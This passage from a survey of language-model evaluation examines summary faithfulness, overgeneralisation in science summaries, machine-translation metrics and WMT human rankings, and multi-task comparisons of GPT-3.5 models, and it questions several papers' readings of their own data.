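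Human checks of recent models on specialist texts have been small. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had one annotator score 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries by three models from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.29 for factual accuracy but 1.55 for unsupported claims, so the models' main fault was adding information that was not in the trial record. These results differ greatly from text-davinci-002's near-perfect faithfulness on short news, although a single annotator with a finer scale could well be stricter than the news annotators were.

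### Science summaries that claim too much

A summary can also mislead without inventing anything, by making a finding sound more general than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

- described a whole category instead of the people studied ("parental warmth is protective")
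- put a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

One study found that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Of the original abstracts, 20 did.

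| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

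GPT-3.5 Turbo looks better than several of its successors here, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest older models as one option for summarising science. They report that its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.058), and the estimated odds of a broad conclusion were still 1.7 times as high as for the abstracts. GPT-3.5 Turbo overgeneralised less than most of the other models, but this result does not show that it avoided overgeneralising. Some newer models also did better than others. ChatGPT-4.5, the latest OpenAI model in the study, produced 41 broad conclusions with the simple request, far fewer than ChatGPT-4o.

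Some of the counted changes are also harmless. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 changed "did not" to "does not". Most annotators in the news studies would surely have called that faithful. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the broader claims went beyond the original text, not whether the evidence justified them.

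But the models also did worse than people given the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles. Freelancers summarising news had been no more faithful than text-davinci-002, so how models compare with people depends heavily on the material and on who the people are.

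## Machine translation, judged by translators and by automatic metrics

For many years, translation researchers relied on BLEU, a score that counts the words a translation shares with a reference translation, even though a sentence can have several good translations. GPT-3 and its successors mostly scored well below specialised translation systems on BLEU. In 2023, professional translators compared outputs and rated a GPT-3.5 model about level with the best systems for most widely used languages, but clearly below them for Icelandic and Hausa.

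### GPT-3's first scores

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three language pairs in both directions. About 93% of the words in its training text were English, and nobody had trained it specifically to translate. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

| Direction | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best supervised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
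| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

When given several examples, GPT-3 matched or beat supervised systems at translating into English, although Brown and colleagues doubted that the French and German figures they had found were the true state of the art. When translating out of English, it fell 11 to 18 points short. GPT-3 was trained mostly on English text, which gives it an advantage when writing English. Brown and colleagues also suspected that the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, hurt translation into Romanian because its developers had built it for almost purely English text.

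The zero-shot scores were poor in both directions. But a single example nearly doubled the Romanian-to-English score, so GPT-3 evidently already had much of the ability, as with the general-knowledge questions in WebQuestions.

### What BLEU counts

BLEU measures precision, where ROUGE can measure recall as well. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. If these shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, then

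BLEU = 100 × *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*BP*, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter, where *r* is the reference's length and *c* is the translation's. Without the penalty, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to match the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the committee will publish its report next week":

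| Translation | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will publish its report next year | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 84 |
| next week the committee will publish its report | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 77 |
| the panel's findings are due out next week | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

The only wrong translation gets the highest score. Programs normally add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating BLEU, so one zero has little effect on the score, but a system that habitually rephrases will still score lower than one that translates word for word.

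### Learned metrics and professional annotators

COMET replaces the counting with a neural network that takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. Its developers fine-tuned a multilingual language model on past human ratings, so it can treat "panel" and "committee" as possible synonyms. According to Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, the main weaknesses of such metrics are that they generalise poorly to languages and kinds of text absent from their training data, and that their scores are hard to interpret. A related metric, COMETkiwi, compares the translation with the source alone.

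Both metrics imitate human judgement, which researchers collect in several ways. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, describe the usual ones:

- In direct assessment, a person rates the translation from 0 to 100.
- In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error, give it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and call it minor or major. A formula turns the errors into a score.
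- In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark minor and major errors without categories and then give a rating from 0 to 100 themselves.

The standard MQM formula counts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. A paragraph with one serious mistranslation, two clumsy phrases and a missing comma would get 7.1 penalty points, mostly for the mistranslation.

Human evaluation takes time and money, and many researchers skip it. Zouhar and Kocmi went through 82 papers on translation models from leading conferences in 2025 and found no human evaluation in 55 of them.

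### Three GPT models against specialised systems

Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?*, tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT in 18 translation directions among ten languages, with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 sentences per direction. They compared these models with Microsoft Translator and, for each direction, a top-ranked system from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The researchers all worked at Microsoft, which sells both Microsoft Translator and access to the GPT models.

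They ran all three GPT models zero-shot in eight directions. The table gives COMET scores, which are comparable within a row but not between rows:

| Direction | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | Best WMT system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 73.2 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Chinese to English | 74.1 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Russian to English | 77.5 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
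| English to German | 82.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 87.2 |
| English to Chinese | 84.0 | 85.8 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| English to Russian | 85.4 | 86.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 |
| French to German | 66.6 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
| German to French | 64.2 | 78.5 | 81.6 | 85.7 |

text-davinci-002, whose news summaries readers had liked so much, trailed the best system everywhere. text-davinci-003 came close to it into English and won from Chinese. ChatGPT did about as well except into Russian, where it fell 9 points behind text-davinci-003. Hendy and colleagues could not explain such differences without knowing more about how OpenAI had trained the models.

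They then took text-davinci-003 through all 18 directions and added examples to the prompt. These are some of the results, again in COMET points:

| Direction | Zero-shot | Five examples | Microsoft Translator | Best WMT system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 84.8 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Japanese to English | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| English to Japanese | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
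| English to Ukrainian | 83.7 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| German to French | 78.5 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 85.7 |
| Icelandic to English | 82.1 | 84.2 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| English to Icelandic | 76.3 | 76.0 | 84.3 | 86.8 |
| Hausa to English | 76.1 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| English to Hausa | 73.3 | 72.6 | 72.5 | 79.8 |

Examples mattered much less than they had for the original GPT-3. Across the six widely used languages, five examples added an average of 0.3 points into English and 0.8 points out of it. Most of the gain out of English came from the first example, if it was a good translation. Choosing examples similar to the sentence being translated gave no further gain. The big exception was German to French, which gained almost 5 points. Hendy and colleagues thought the example helped the model answer in the right language, which depends more on understanding the request than on knowing French.

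The paper's text describes GPT's results slightly more favourably than its scores support. It reports that text-davinci-003 beat both rivals from English to Japanese, but the model's best score there was 88.4, below the WMT system's 89.3.

Icelandic and Hausa are low-resource languages, which means little training text is available in them. When translating into Icelandic, the model scored 10 points below the best research system, and adding examples to the prompt did not help. It trailed the best research systems by less for Hausa, and its zero-shot translations beat the commercial Microsoft Translator both into and out of Hausa.

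Some of the shortfall also came from giving the model one sentence at a time. When it received up to 16 sentences of a document in one zero-shot prompt, its English-to-German COMET score rose from 85.6 to 86.5 and its BLEU score from 31.8 to 34.2. The number of requests fell from 2,037 to 235.

### Translators disagreed with BLEU

For the human evaluation, Hendy and colleagues sampled 425 pairs of differing translations per direction. Each pair had one translation by the best WMT system and one by text-davinci-003 with five examples. Five professional translators for each direction rated them against the source text, so they could not penalise a translation for departing from a reference. Although this evaluation was few-shot, examples had only a small effect, so zero-shot output would probably have fared similarly in most directions.

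The translators preferred GPT in four directions and put it roughly level in most of the others between widely used languages. Icelandic and Hausa lagged far behind. In the four directions that GPT won, the automatic scores were as follows, with GPT's first and the WMT system's second:

| Direction | BLEU | COMET | COMETkiwi (no reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 47.5 / 64.2 | 86.9 / 89.0 | 82.5 / 82.5 |
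| Chinese to English | 23.8 / 33.5 | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.7 / 77.7 |
| English to Chinese | 43.7 / 44.8 | 87.0 / 86.7 | 82.2 / 82.0 |
| German to French | 39.3 / 58.4 | 83.2 / 85.7 | 80.7 / 79.5 |

BLEU ranked the wrong system first in all four comparisons, once by 19 points, and COMET did so in two. COMETkiwi, the only metric that doesn't use reference translations, scored GPT level or ahead in all four. The references are therefore a likely cause of the errors, and comparing with them in a more sophisticated way only partly fixes the problem. A BLEU score of 64 is also suspiciously high if humans translated the references freely. Perhaps the reference translators started from machine output, which would favour any system that produces similar wording.

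Hendy and colleagues traced another part of the gap to news from Chinese outlets, which tends to open with set phrases. A system trained on many such articles and their translations reproduces the usual English versions of these phrases, whereas GPT wrote ordinary English news prose. GPT's BLEU score on Chinese news was 23.3, against 31.3 for the WMT system, but their COMET scores were nearly equal, at 81.7 and 82.1.

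GPT also translated less literally. A German sentence about scrapped locomotives begins with the exception, and Microsoft Translator kept that order: "With the exception of E 95 02, all locomotives were dismantled." GPT wrote "All locomotives were dismantled except for the E 95 02." Both are correct, but GPT's version would share far fewer word sequences with a reference that followed the German order. ROUGE scores for news summaries conflicted with readers' judgments in a similar way.

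Freer translation has risks. GPT more often added a full stop that the source lacked, and it left slightly more source words without a counterpart, which can mean paraphrase or omission. In one case it expanded the abbreviation "CAA" into the Chinese for "Citizen Law", a name that the English sentence did not contain. Hendy and colleagues also found GPT's English more fluent than Microsoft Translator's when translating from seven of eight languages. However, they measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that may give GPT's output better scores simply because of its style.

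GPT had an advantage on badly written input. Specialised systems learn from translated sentence pairs scraped from the web, including ones with mistakes. In English-to-Chinese translation, GPT's lead over Microsoft Translator on COMETkiwi grew from 0.2 points on the most regular third of the sentences to 1.6 points on the oddest third. People who checked the Japanese output also noticed that GPT did better on misspelt, short or colloquial sentences and worse on complex ones.

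### Translating through a third language

Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, tested ChatGPT before OpenAI released an API for it, so they had to enter sentences by hand and used only 50 from each test set. ChatGPT came fairly close to Google Translate between German and English. Its BLEU score was about 10% lower than Google's from Romanian to English and about 46% lower from English to Romanian. Fifty sentences are too few to confirm a difference of a point or two, but the English-to-Romanian gap is very unlikely to be noise, and GPT-3 had shown the same weakness in writing Romanian three years earlier.

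Pivot prompting noticeably improved ChatGPT's translations between distant languages. ChatGPT first translated a German or Romanian sentence into English, and then into Chinese. This makes sense for a model that has seen far more English than any other language, and conventional systems commonly go through English for the same reason. However, translating through English can lose information, such as the difference between the German formal and informal "you".

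Translating through English first is not always worthwhile. Text-davinci-003, given one example, scored 86.1 to 86.4 on COMET when translating directly from French to German, compared with 85.4 for Microsoft Translator. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Jiao and colleagues tested it and found it comparable with commercial products even for distant languages. They then added "Yes With GPT-4 As The Engine" to their paper's title.

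### Fresh tests and human rankings at WMT

The best regular evidence on newer models comes from WMT. Every year its organisers release new texts that models are unlikely to have seen in training. Developers submit translations of these texts, and people judge them.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how this worked in 2025:

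1. The organisers collected recent material, including news from February 2025, social media threads from March and April, and an amateur story from April. All of it was original writing in the source language, since translated text makes an unnatural source.
2. For news, speech and social media, a program predicted from the source alone how hard each document would be to translate. The organisers kept the hardest.
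3. Agencies produced human translations, which served as references and also competed.
4. Automatic metrics cut the field to about 18 systems per language pair.
5. Annotators judged these systems with ESA for 14 language pairs and with MQM for two. They saw the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.
6. Systems went into separate ranks only where a statistical test told their scores apart.

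The subtitles of the yearly WMT findings reflect the rise of general language models. In 2023, when the field included GPT-4 prompted with five examples, the subtitle was "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) was subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine of that year's eleven language pairs. The 2025 subtitle was "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

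By 2025, all but one of the outside teams used language models in some form. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 of the 16 language pairs, with a zero-shot prompt that asked for the whole document at once. Five years earlier, GPT-3 had needed examples to compete with supervised systems in even one translation direction. No online translation service came first in 2025, though one reached third or fourth place for Serbian. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a set of slides by one of the organisers, therefore overstates slightly when it places conventional engines such as Google Translate and DeepL below the language models on every task.

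Human translations reached the winning group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. This doesn't show that Gemini translates better than a good professional, because the agencies varied, the texts were deliberately hard, and annotators looking for errors give little credit for style. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that this focus on errors explains why the literary texts, oddly, got the highest scores.

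Translation quality also still varies between languages. For Icelandic, the human translation scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on a 100-point scale. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the top system averaged 11.5 points, while the top system for every other language pair averaged more than 80.

### Winning on metrics without winning over people

The 2025 results also include the clearest failure of learned metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from China, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but annotators ranked it considerably lower. It was still a strong small model, in the winning group for ten language pairs among open systems of up to 20 billion parameters.

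The organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some developers optimise for the metrics used in the ranking. A system can generate many translations and keep the one that a COMET-like metric rates highest, or it can train with the metric as its reward. Both methods raise the score more than the quality. This is the opposite of the problem with BLEU, which scored GPT's translations too low because they did not resemble the references.

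Many researchers have since turned to large language models as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on a translation model, dropped two well-known learned metrics because they no longer tracked human ratings, and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade accuracy and fluency instead. However, according to Almaghout and colleagues' summary of WMT's 2025 comparison of metrics, language-model judges were best at ranking whole systems, but simpler similarity measures did better on individual passages.

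### How far annotators agree

All of this treats human judgement as the standard, but annotators often disagree. At WMT in 2025, all the annotators for a language pair also rated one common batch of translations. The correlation between their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, ranged from 0.96 among three annotators for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 among four for Maasai. It was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, with about 40 experienced annotators each. The Chinese and Japanese correlations may be low partly because most of the translations were good, which left only small differences to rate. The 0.96 is somewhat suspicious too, because it is so high for a matter of judgement.

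Marking individual errors is harder still. Almaghout and colleagues compared annotators on MQM data from 2023, in which three annotators had marked each passage. When any overlap between two marked stretches of text counted as a match, the F1 between annotators was 0.51 overall, 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The F1 for identifying passages with no errors was only 0.10. As systems improve, their rankings depend more on minor errors, on which annotators agree less than on major ones.

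Annotators' training makes a large difference. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT and compared other people's markings with theirs:

| Who marked the errors | Share of the experts' errors found (%) | Share of serious errors found (%) | Share of own markings that experts shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
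| Another expert | 46.8 | 65.3 | 44.3 |
| Bilinguals without translation training, two versions side by side | 39.3 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| Same, one version at a time | 31.8 | 49.8 | 46.4 |
| WMT annotators | 12.3 | 26.6 | 61.9 |

The WMT annotators seldom marked anything the experts considered acceptable, but they missed nearly three quarters of the serious errors. The comparison is somewhat hard on them because the experts followed a more detailed protocol that Popov and colleagues had developed. It also covers only one language, Russian.

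Disagreement between annotators affects a ranking less than these figures suggest. Each WMT system received about 400 ratings per language pair, and random differences between annotators largely cancel out in an average of that size. But if annotators read quickly and miss subtle mistranslations, fluent systems will score too high relative to accurate ones, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not correct this bias.

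Language models may soon mark translation errors better than the average annotator. Popov and colleagues combined three models into an evaluator that found 60.3% of the errors experts had marked, and 45.8% of its own markings matched the experts'. It agreed with the experts slightly better than another expert did. Almaghout and colleagues found that models mostly fell below human agreement on the 2023 data, but they tested older or open models without examples, while Popov and colleagues used carefully checked examples.

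### The 2026 round

WMT changed its method again in 2026. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the task covered 23 translation directions. WMT (2026) planned to show annotators several systems' translations together and to stop using automatic metrics to decide which systems people judged. Instead, weaker systems would get fewer and fewer ratings as the evaluation went on. The findings, published in October 2026, are subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Seeing translations side by side should help annotators, judging by the Russian data above, where it raised the share of errors that untrained bilinguals found from 31.8% to 39.3%.

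WMT told metric developers that the references, where they exist, are now machine translations that people corrected or a program selected and checked. This saves money on difficult texts, but it brings back the problem with BLEU in the GPT-3.5 tests, because systems score higher if they phrase things like the machine output the reference came from.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an entry in that year's metrics competition, used a language model to rank the competing translations without reference translations. GPT-5.5 and two specialised systems, Wayfinder and Lumen, ranked near the top, and small open models near the bottom. Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the corrected versions are more polished or the model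 ranks text higher when it stays close to the source, as machine translation tends to do.

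## Surveys that give the same models many tasks

Most studies in the earlier sections tested one kind of task, each with its own prompts and model versions. A gap between ChatGPT's exam scores and its name-extraction scores could therefore come from the model or from the researchers' choices. In 2022 and 2023, several groups tried to avoid this problem by using the same set-up for many tasks. They found that the models' abilities varied greatly between tasks, and that newer members of the GPT-3 family often scored below older ones.

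### ChatGPT and its predecessor on 20 datasets

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, compared gpt-3.5-turbo with text-davinci-003 on 20 datasets in seven categories. All their own tests were zero-shot. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Task | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 78.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
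| Last Letter | Joining the last letters of several words | 70.2 | 54.4 | 99.4 |
| Coin Flip | Whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it | 65.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Date Understanding | Working out a date | 72.6 | 77.0 | 65.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 73.7 | 74.9 | 82.3 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 85.9 | 80.1 | 95.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 87.3 | 84.7 | 91.2 |
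| MuTual | Choosing the next line of a conversation | 76.2 | 75.2 | 93.5 |
| SST2 | Whether a film review is positive | 93.7 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| SAMSum | Summarising a chat | 31.0 | 32.4 | 40.5 |
| CoNLL-2003 | Finding names | 53.2 | 53.5 | 94.6 |

SAMSum scores are the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, CoNLL-2003 scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy in per cent.

Qin and colleagues label the last column "fine-tuning", but the figures in its first five rows come from few-shot prompts to two large general models, OpenAI's Codex and Google's PaLM, which nobody had trained on the tasks. On GSM8K, ChatGPT therefore beat a few-shot general model rather than a model fine-tuned for the task. Seven of the 20 datasets do have a fine-tuned comparison, and ChatGPT lost on all seven, by margins ranging from 4 points (sentiment) to 41 points (named entity recognition).

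For the reasoning tests, Qin and colleagues ran each model with a plain prompt and with "Let's think step by step", then kept the higher score. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, text-davinci-003 got 93% with the plain prompt and 64% with the longer one. Someone with a new task would not know in advance which prompt to use, so the reported scores are somewhat higher than that person should expect.

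The strangest result is on the coin-flip task, where ChatGPT with the plain prompt got only 21.8% of 500 questions right, although guessing "yes" or "no" should give about 50%. Bad luck cannot explain a score that low, so the model either was systematically wrong or often gave neither answer. Qin and colleagues saw invalid answers on other tests, where ChatGPT answered "It is unclear" to a yes-or-no question or called a review "neutral" when the prompt allowed only "positive" and "negative". If ChatGPT guessed whenever it did answer "yes" or "no", a score of 21.8% would mean that 56% of its responses were unusable. The paper doesn't report the share of unusable responses, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to poor reasoning.

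### How firm are the category verdicts?

Qin and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was better than text-davinci-003 at natural language inference, question answering and dialogue. However, 13 of their 20 datasets test reasoning, and five of the seven categories contain only one dataset, so some of these conclusions are based on a single dataset.

- The dialogue verdict comes from a lead of 1 point on 886 questions, or about nine questions.
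- One of the two inference datasets, CB, has only 56 items. ChatGPT's lead of 5.4 points there is three items.
- The question-answering verdict comes from a lead of 2.6 points on BoolQ, and much of that lead reflects how often the right answer is "yes".

ChatGPT's 2.6-point lead over text-davinci-003 on BoolQ depends partly on the dataset having more "yes" questions than "no" questions. ChatGPT got 88.9% of the "yes" questions right, against 81.1% for text-davinci-003, but only 84.6% of the "no" questions, against 90.6%. These figures imply that the right answer is "yes" for about 62% of the questions. With an even split, the lead would shrink to 0.9 points, which could easily be noise. On RTE, ChatGPT is likewise far better when the second text follows from the first and clearly worse when it doesn't.

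Qin and colleagues interpret this as a strength at "handling factual input", possibly a result of human feedback. A simpler description is that ChatGPT was more likely to answer yes. It still led by about 5 points on RTE, where the two answers are about equally common, so there may also be some real improvement, though the comparison used only 277 items.

The finding on names is much firmer. Both models had an F1 of about 53 on CoNLL-2003, with ChatGPT scoring 87.2 for persons and 4.1 for the vague "miscellaneous" type. When Qin and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 for each type of name separately, its F1 fell to 34.8. Xie and colleagues had found the opposite with gpt-3.5-turbo, which did better on all seven of their datasets when asked for one type at a time. Their prompts kept the earlier answers in the conversation, which may have stopped the model from listing the same name under several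 types.

### Did long summaries lower ChatGPT's ROUGE score?

SAMSum consists of short chats, each with a brief reference summary. In one, Eric and Rob talk about a comedian, and the reference summary is that they are going to watch a stand-up on YouTube. ChatGPT also described the comedy routine and mentioned that the two found it funny and signed off with "TTYL".

Its summaries averaged 36.6 words, compared with 20.0 in the references and 23.3 for text-davinci-003. Qin and colleagues suspected that this was why its ROUGE scores were lower. They tested the idea by asking ChatGPT for no more than 25 words:

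| Summaries | Average words | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no limit | 36.6 | 31.0 |
| ChatGPT, 25-word limit | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-003, no limit | 23.3 | 32.4 |

The shorter summaries were almost the same length as text-davinci-003's but scored 1.8 points lower, compared with 1.4 for the longer ones. Length alone doesn't explain the gap.

A rough calculation suggests why cutting the summaries made so little difference. ROUGE-1 is an F1 score, so the number of shared words is about

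shared words = ROUGE-1 × (words in the summary + words in the reference) ÷ 2

Without a length limit, ChatGPT's ROUGE-1 was 42.4, which means its summaries shared about 12 words with the reference (0.424 × (36.6 + 20.0) ÷ 2). The same calculation gives 9.5 words for text-davinci-003, whose ROUGE-1 was 44.0. ChatGPT's summaries therefore contained more of the reference's words, but also many others, which lowered precision. If ChatGPT had shortened its summaries by cutting only words that were not in the reference, its ROUGE-1 would have risen to about 56, above the best fine-tuned model's 50.1. Instead, its average score stayed flat. If ROUGE-1 also stayed flat, the short summaries shared about 9 words with the reference, so about three of the 14 words that ChatGPT dropped were matches, and the loss in recall cancelled the gain in precision.

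Qin and colleagues go too far in concluding that a length limit may harm ChatGPT's summarisation ability. The limit lowered its ROUGE score by only 0.4 points, and readers of news summaries had previously preferred a model that trailed by far more. The study did not test whether readers preferred the shorter summaries.

### Six models from one family

Ye and colleagues asked a different question, namely whether each new OpenAI model improved on the last. They ran six models on 21 datasets covering nine tasks. The table gives zero-shot scores for the four models of the GPT-3.5 series, in order of descent:

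| Dataset | Task | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Inference | 48.0 | 45.5 | 63.7 | 67.9 |
| SNLI | Inference | 57.0 | 38.1 | 68.6 | 64.7 |
| WSC273 | What a pronoun refers to | 50.0 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 66.6 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 36.0 | 69.5 | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 94.0 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 91.1 |
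| SQuAD 1.1 | Questions about a paragraph | 83.4 | 89.0 | 78.2 | 65.7 |
| CoNLL-2003 | Finding names | 66.0 | 55.5 | 51.8 | 44.8 |
| TACRED | Relations | 15.0 | 12.2 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Daily547 | Parts of speech in tweets | 39.9 | 48.4 | 64.7 | Unusable |

With one set of prompts, accuracy on MNLI rose by 22 points from text-davinci-002 to gpt-3.5-turbo, while F1 on CoNLL-2003 fell by nearly 11. Averaged over three prompts, the MNLI gain drops to 16 points and the CoNLL-2003 loss stays about the same.

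The original davinci had low zero-shot scores on both CoNLL-2003 and MNLI, but for different reasons. On CoNLL-2003, only 33% of its responses were usable, and its F1 was 10.9. Three solved examples raised these figures to 72% and 46.6. On MNLI, all its zero-shot responses were usable, but its accuracy was 30%, about what guessing would give, and three examples raised it only to 34%. The examples seem to have helped davinci list names in the right format, but not determine whether one sentence follows from another.

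Examples can also make a model look better without any real gain. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, davinci's accuracy rose from 32% to 68% with three examples. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if davinci gave the same answer to every question without examples and the other answer to every question with them.

Ye and colleagues also altered the test texts with a program called TextFlint and found no general improvement in robustness from one model to the next. The MNLI results are typical. Adding a sentence lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy from 64% to 34%, but gpt-3.5-turbo's only from 69% to 59%. When the program changed numbers instead, text-davinci-003 fell from 68% to 52%, and gpt-3.5-turbo from 70% to 22%.

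### Was there an alignment tax?

Ye and colleagues attributed the losses to the "alignment tax" that Ouyang and colleagues had seen when they trained InstructGPT. They claimed that text-davinci-002 performed similarly to or worse than code-davinci-002, the model it came from, on most tasks. They also claimed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which produced text-davinci-003, made responses more human-like without directly improving performance.

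Counting the rises and falls in their full table of zero-shot scores gives a different picture. A model that produced no usable answers counts here as scoring lower:

| Step | Training added | Datasets with a higher score | Datasets with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 | Supervised instruction tuning | 10 | 11 |
| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 14 | 7 |
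| text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo | Optimisation for chat | 7 | 14 |

text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning, scored higher than its predecessor on two thirds of the datasets, seven of them by more than 10 points. Ye and colleagues say it was worse at sentiment classification and semantic matching (judging whether two texts mean the same), but in the same table it scored 1 point higher on the one sentiment dataset and 12 points higher on QQP, a semantic matching dataset. The clearest zero-shot losses came when the model was optimised for chat.

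The sample sizes also differ. Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset, text-davinci-002 on 1,000, and the two later models on all of them, which could mean more than 10,000. The 2.5-point drop on MNLI in the first step is therefore well within sampling error. They thought the limited samples did not affect the overall trend. This is reasonable for the large changes between the later models, but not for the first step, which is their main evidence for an alignment tax.

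Models lose some points because of the form of their answers rather than the content. Ye and colleagues noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo tends to answer SQuAD questions in full sentences. One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary is said to have appeared at Lourdes, and the reference answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". The reply "Mary appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous" is correct, but only three of its six words match the reference, so its F1 is 0.67. Including one solved example in the prompt raised gpt-3.5-turbo's average F1 on SQuAD 1.1 from 55 to 80.

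Examples had a similar effect on recognising names. With no examples, gpt-3.5-turbo trailed text-davinci-003 on CoNLL-2003 by 7 points on average. With three examples, both scored 57.7. Training for chat probably changed how the model interprets an instruction without examples, since three examples would be unlikely to repair a damaged ability to recognise names. Anyone who uses the model zero-shot still gets the weaker performance.

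Differences in training that OpenAI did not disclose may also affect the scores. text-davinci-001 scored 86.2 on SQuAD 1.1, above both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, but only 20.2 on CoNLL-2003. Ye and colleagues suspected that its instruction data had included reading comprehension but not name extraction. If so, a model's scores partly reflect which tasks the contractors happened to write examples for. gpt-3.5-turbo may also be a smaller model than text-davinci-003. An alignment tax may explain the falling scores, but these comparisons cannot separate it from the other possible explanations.

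### Wider surveys with smaller samples

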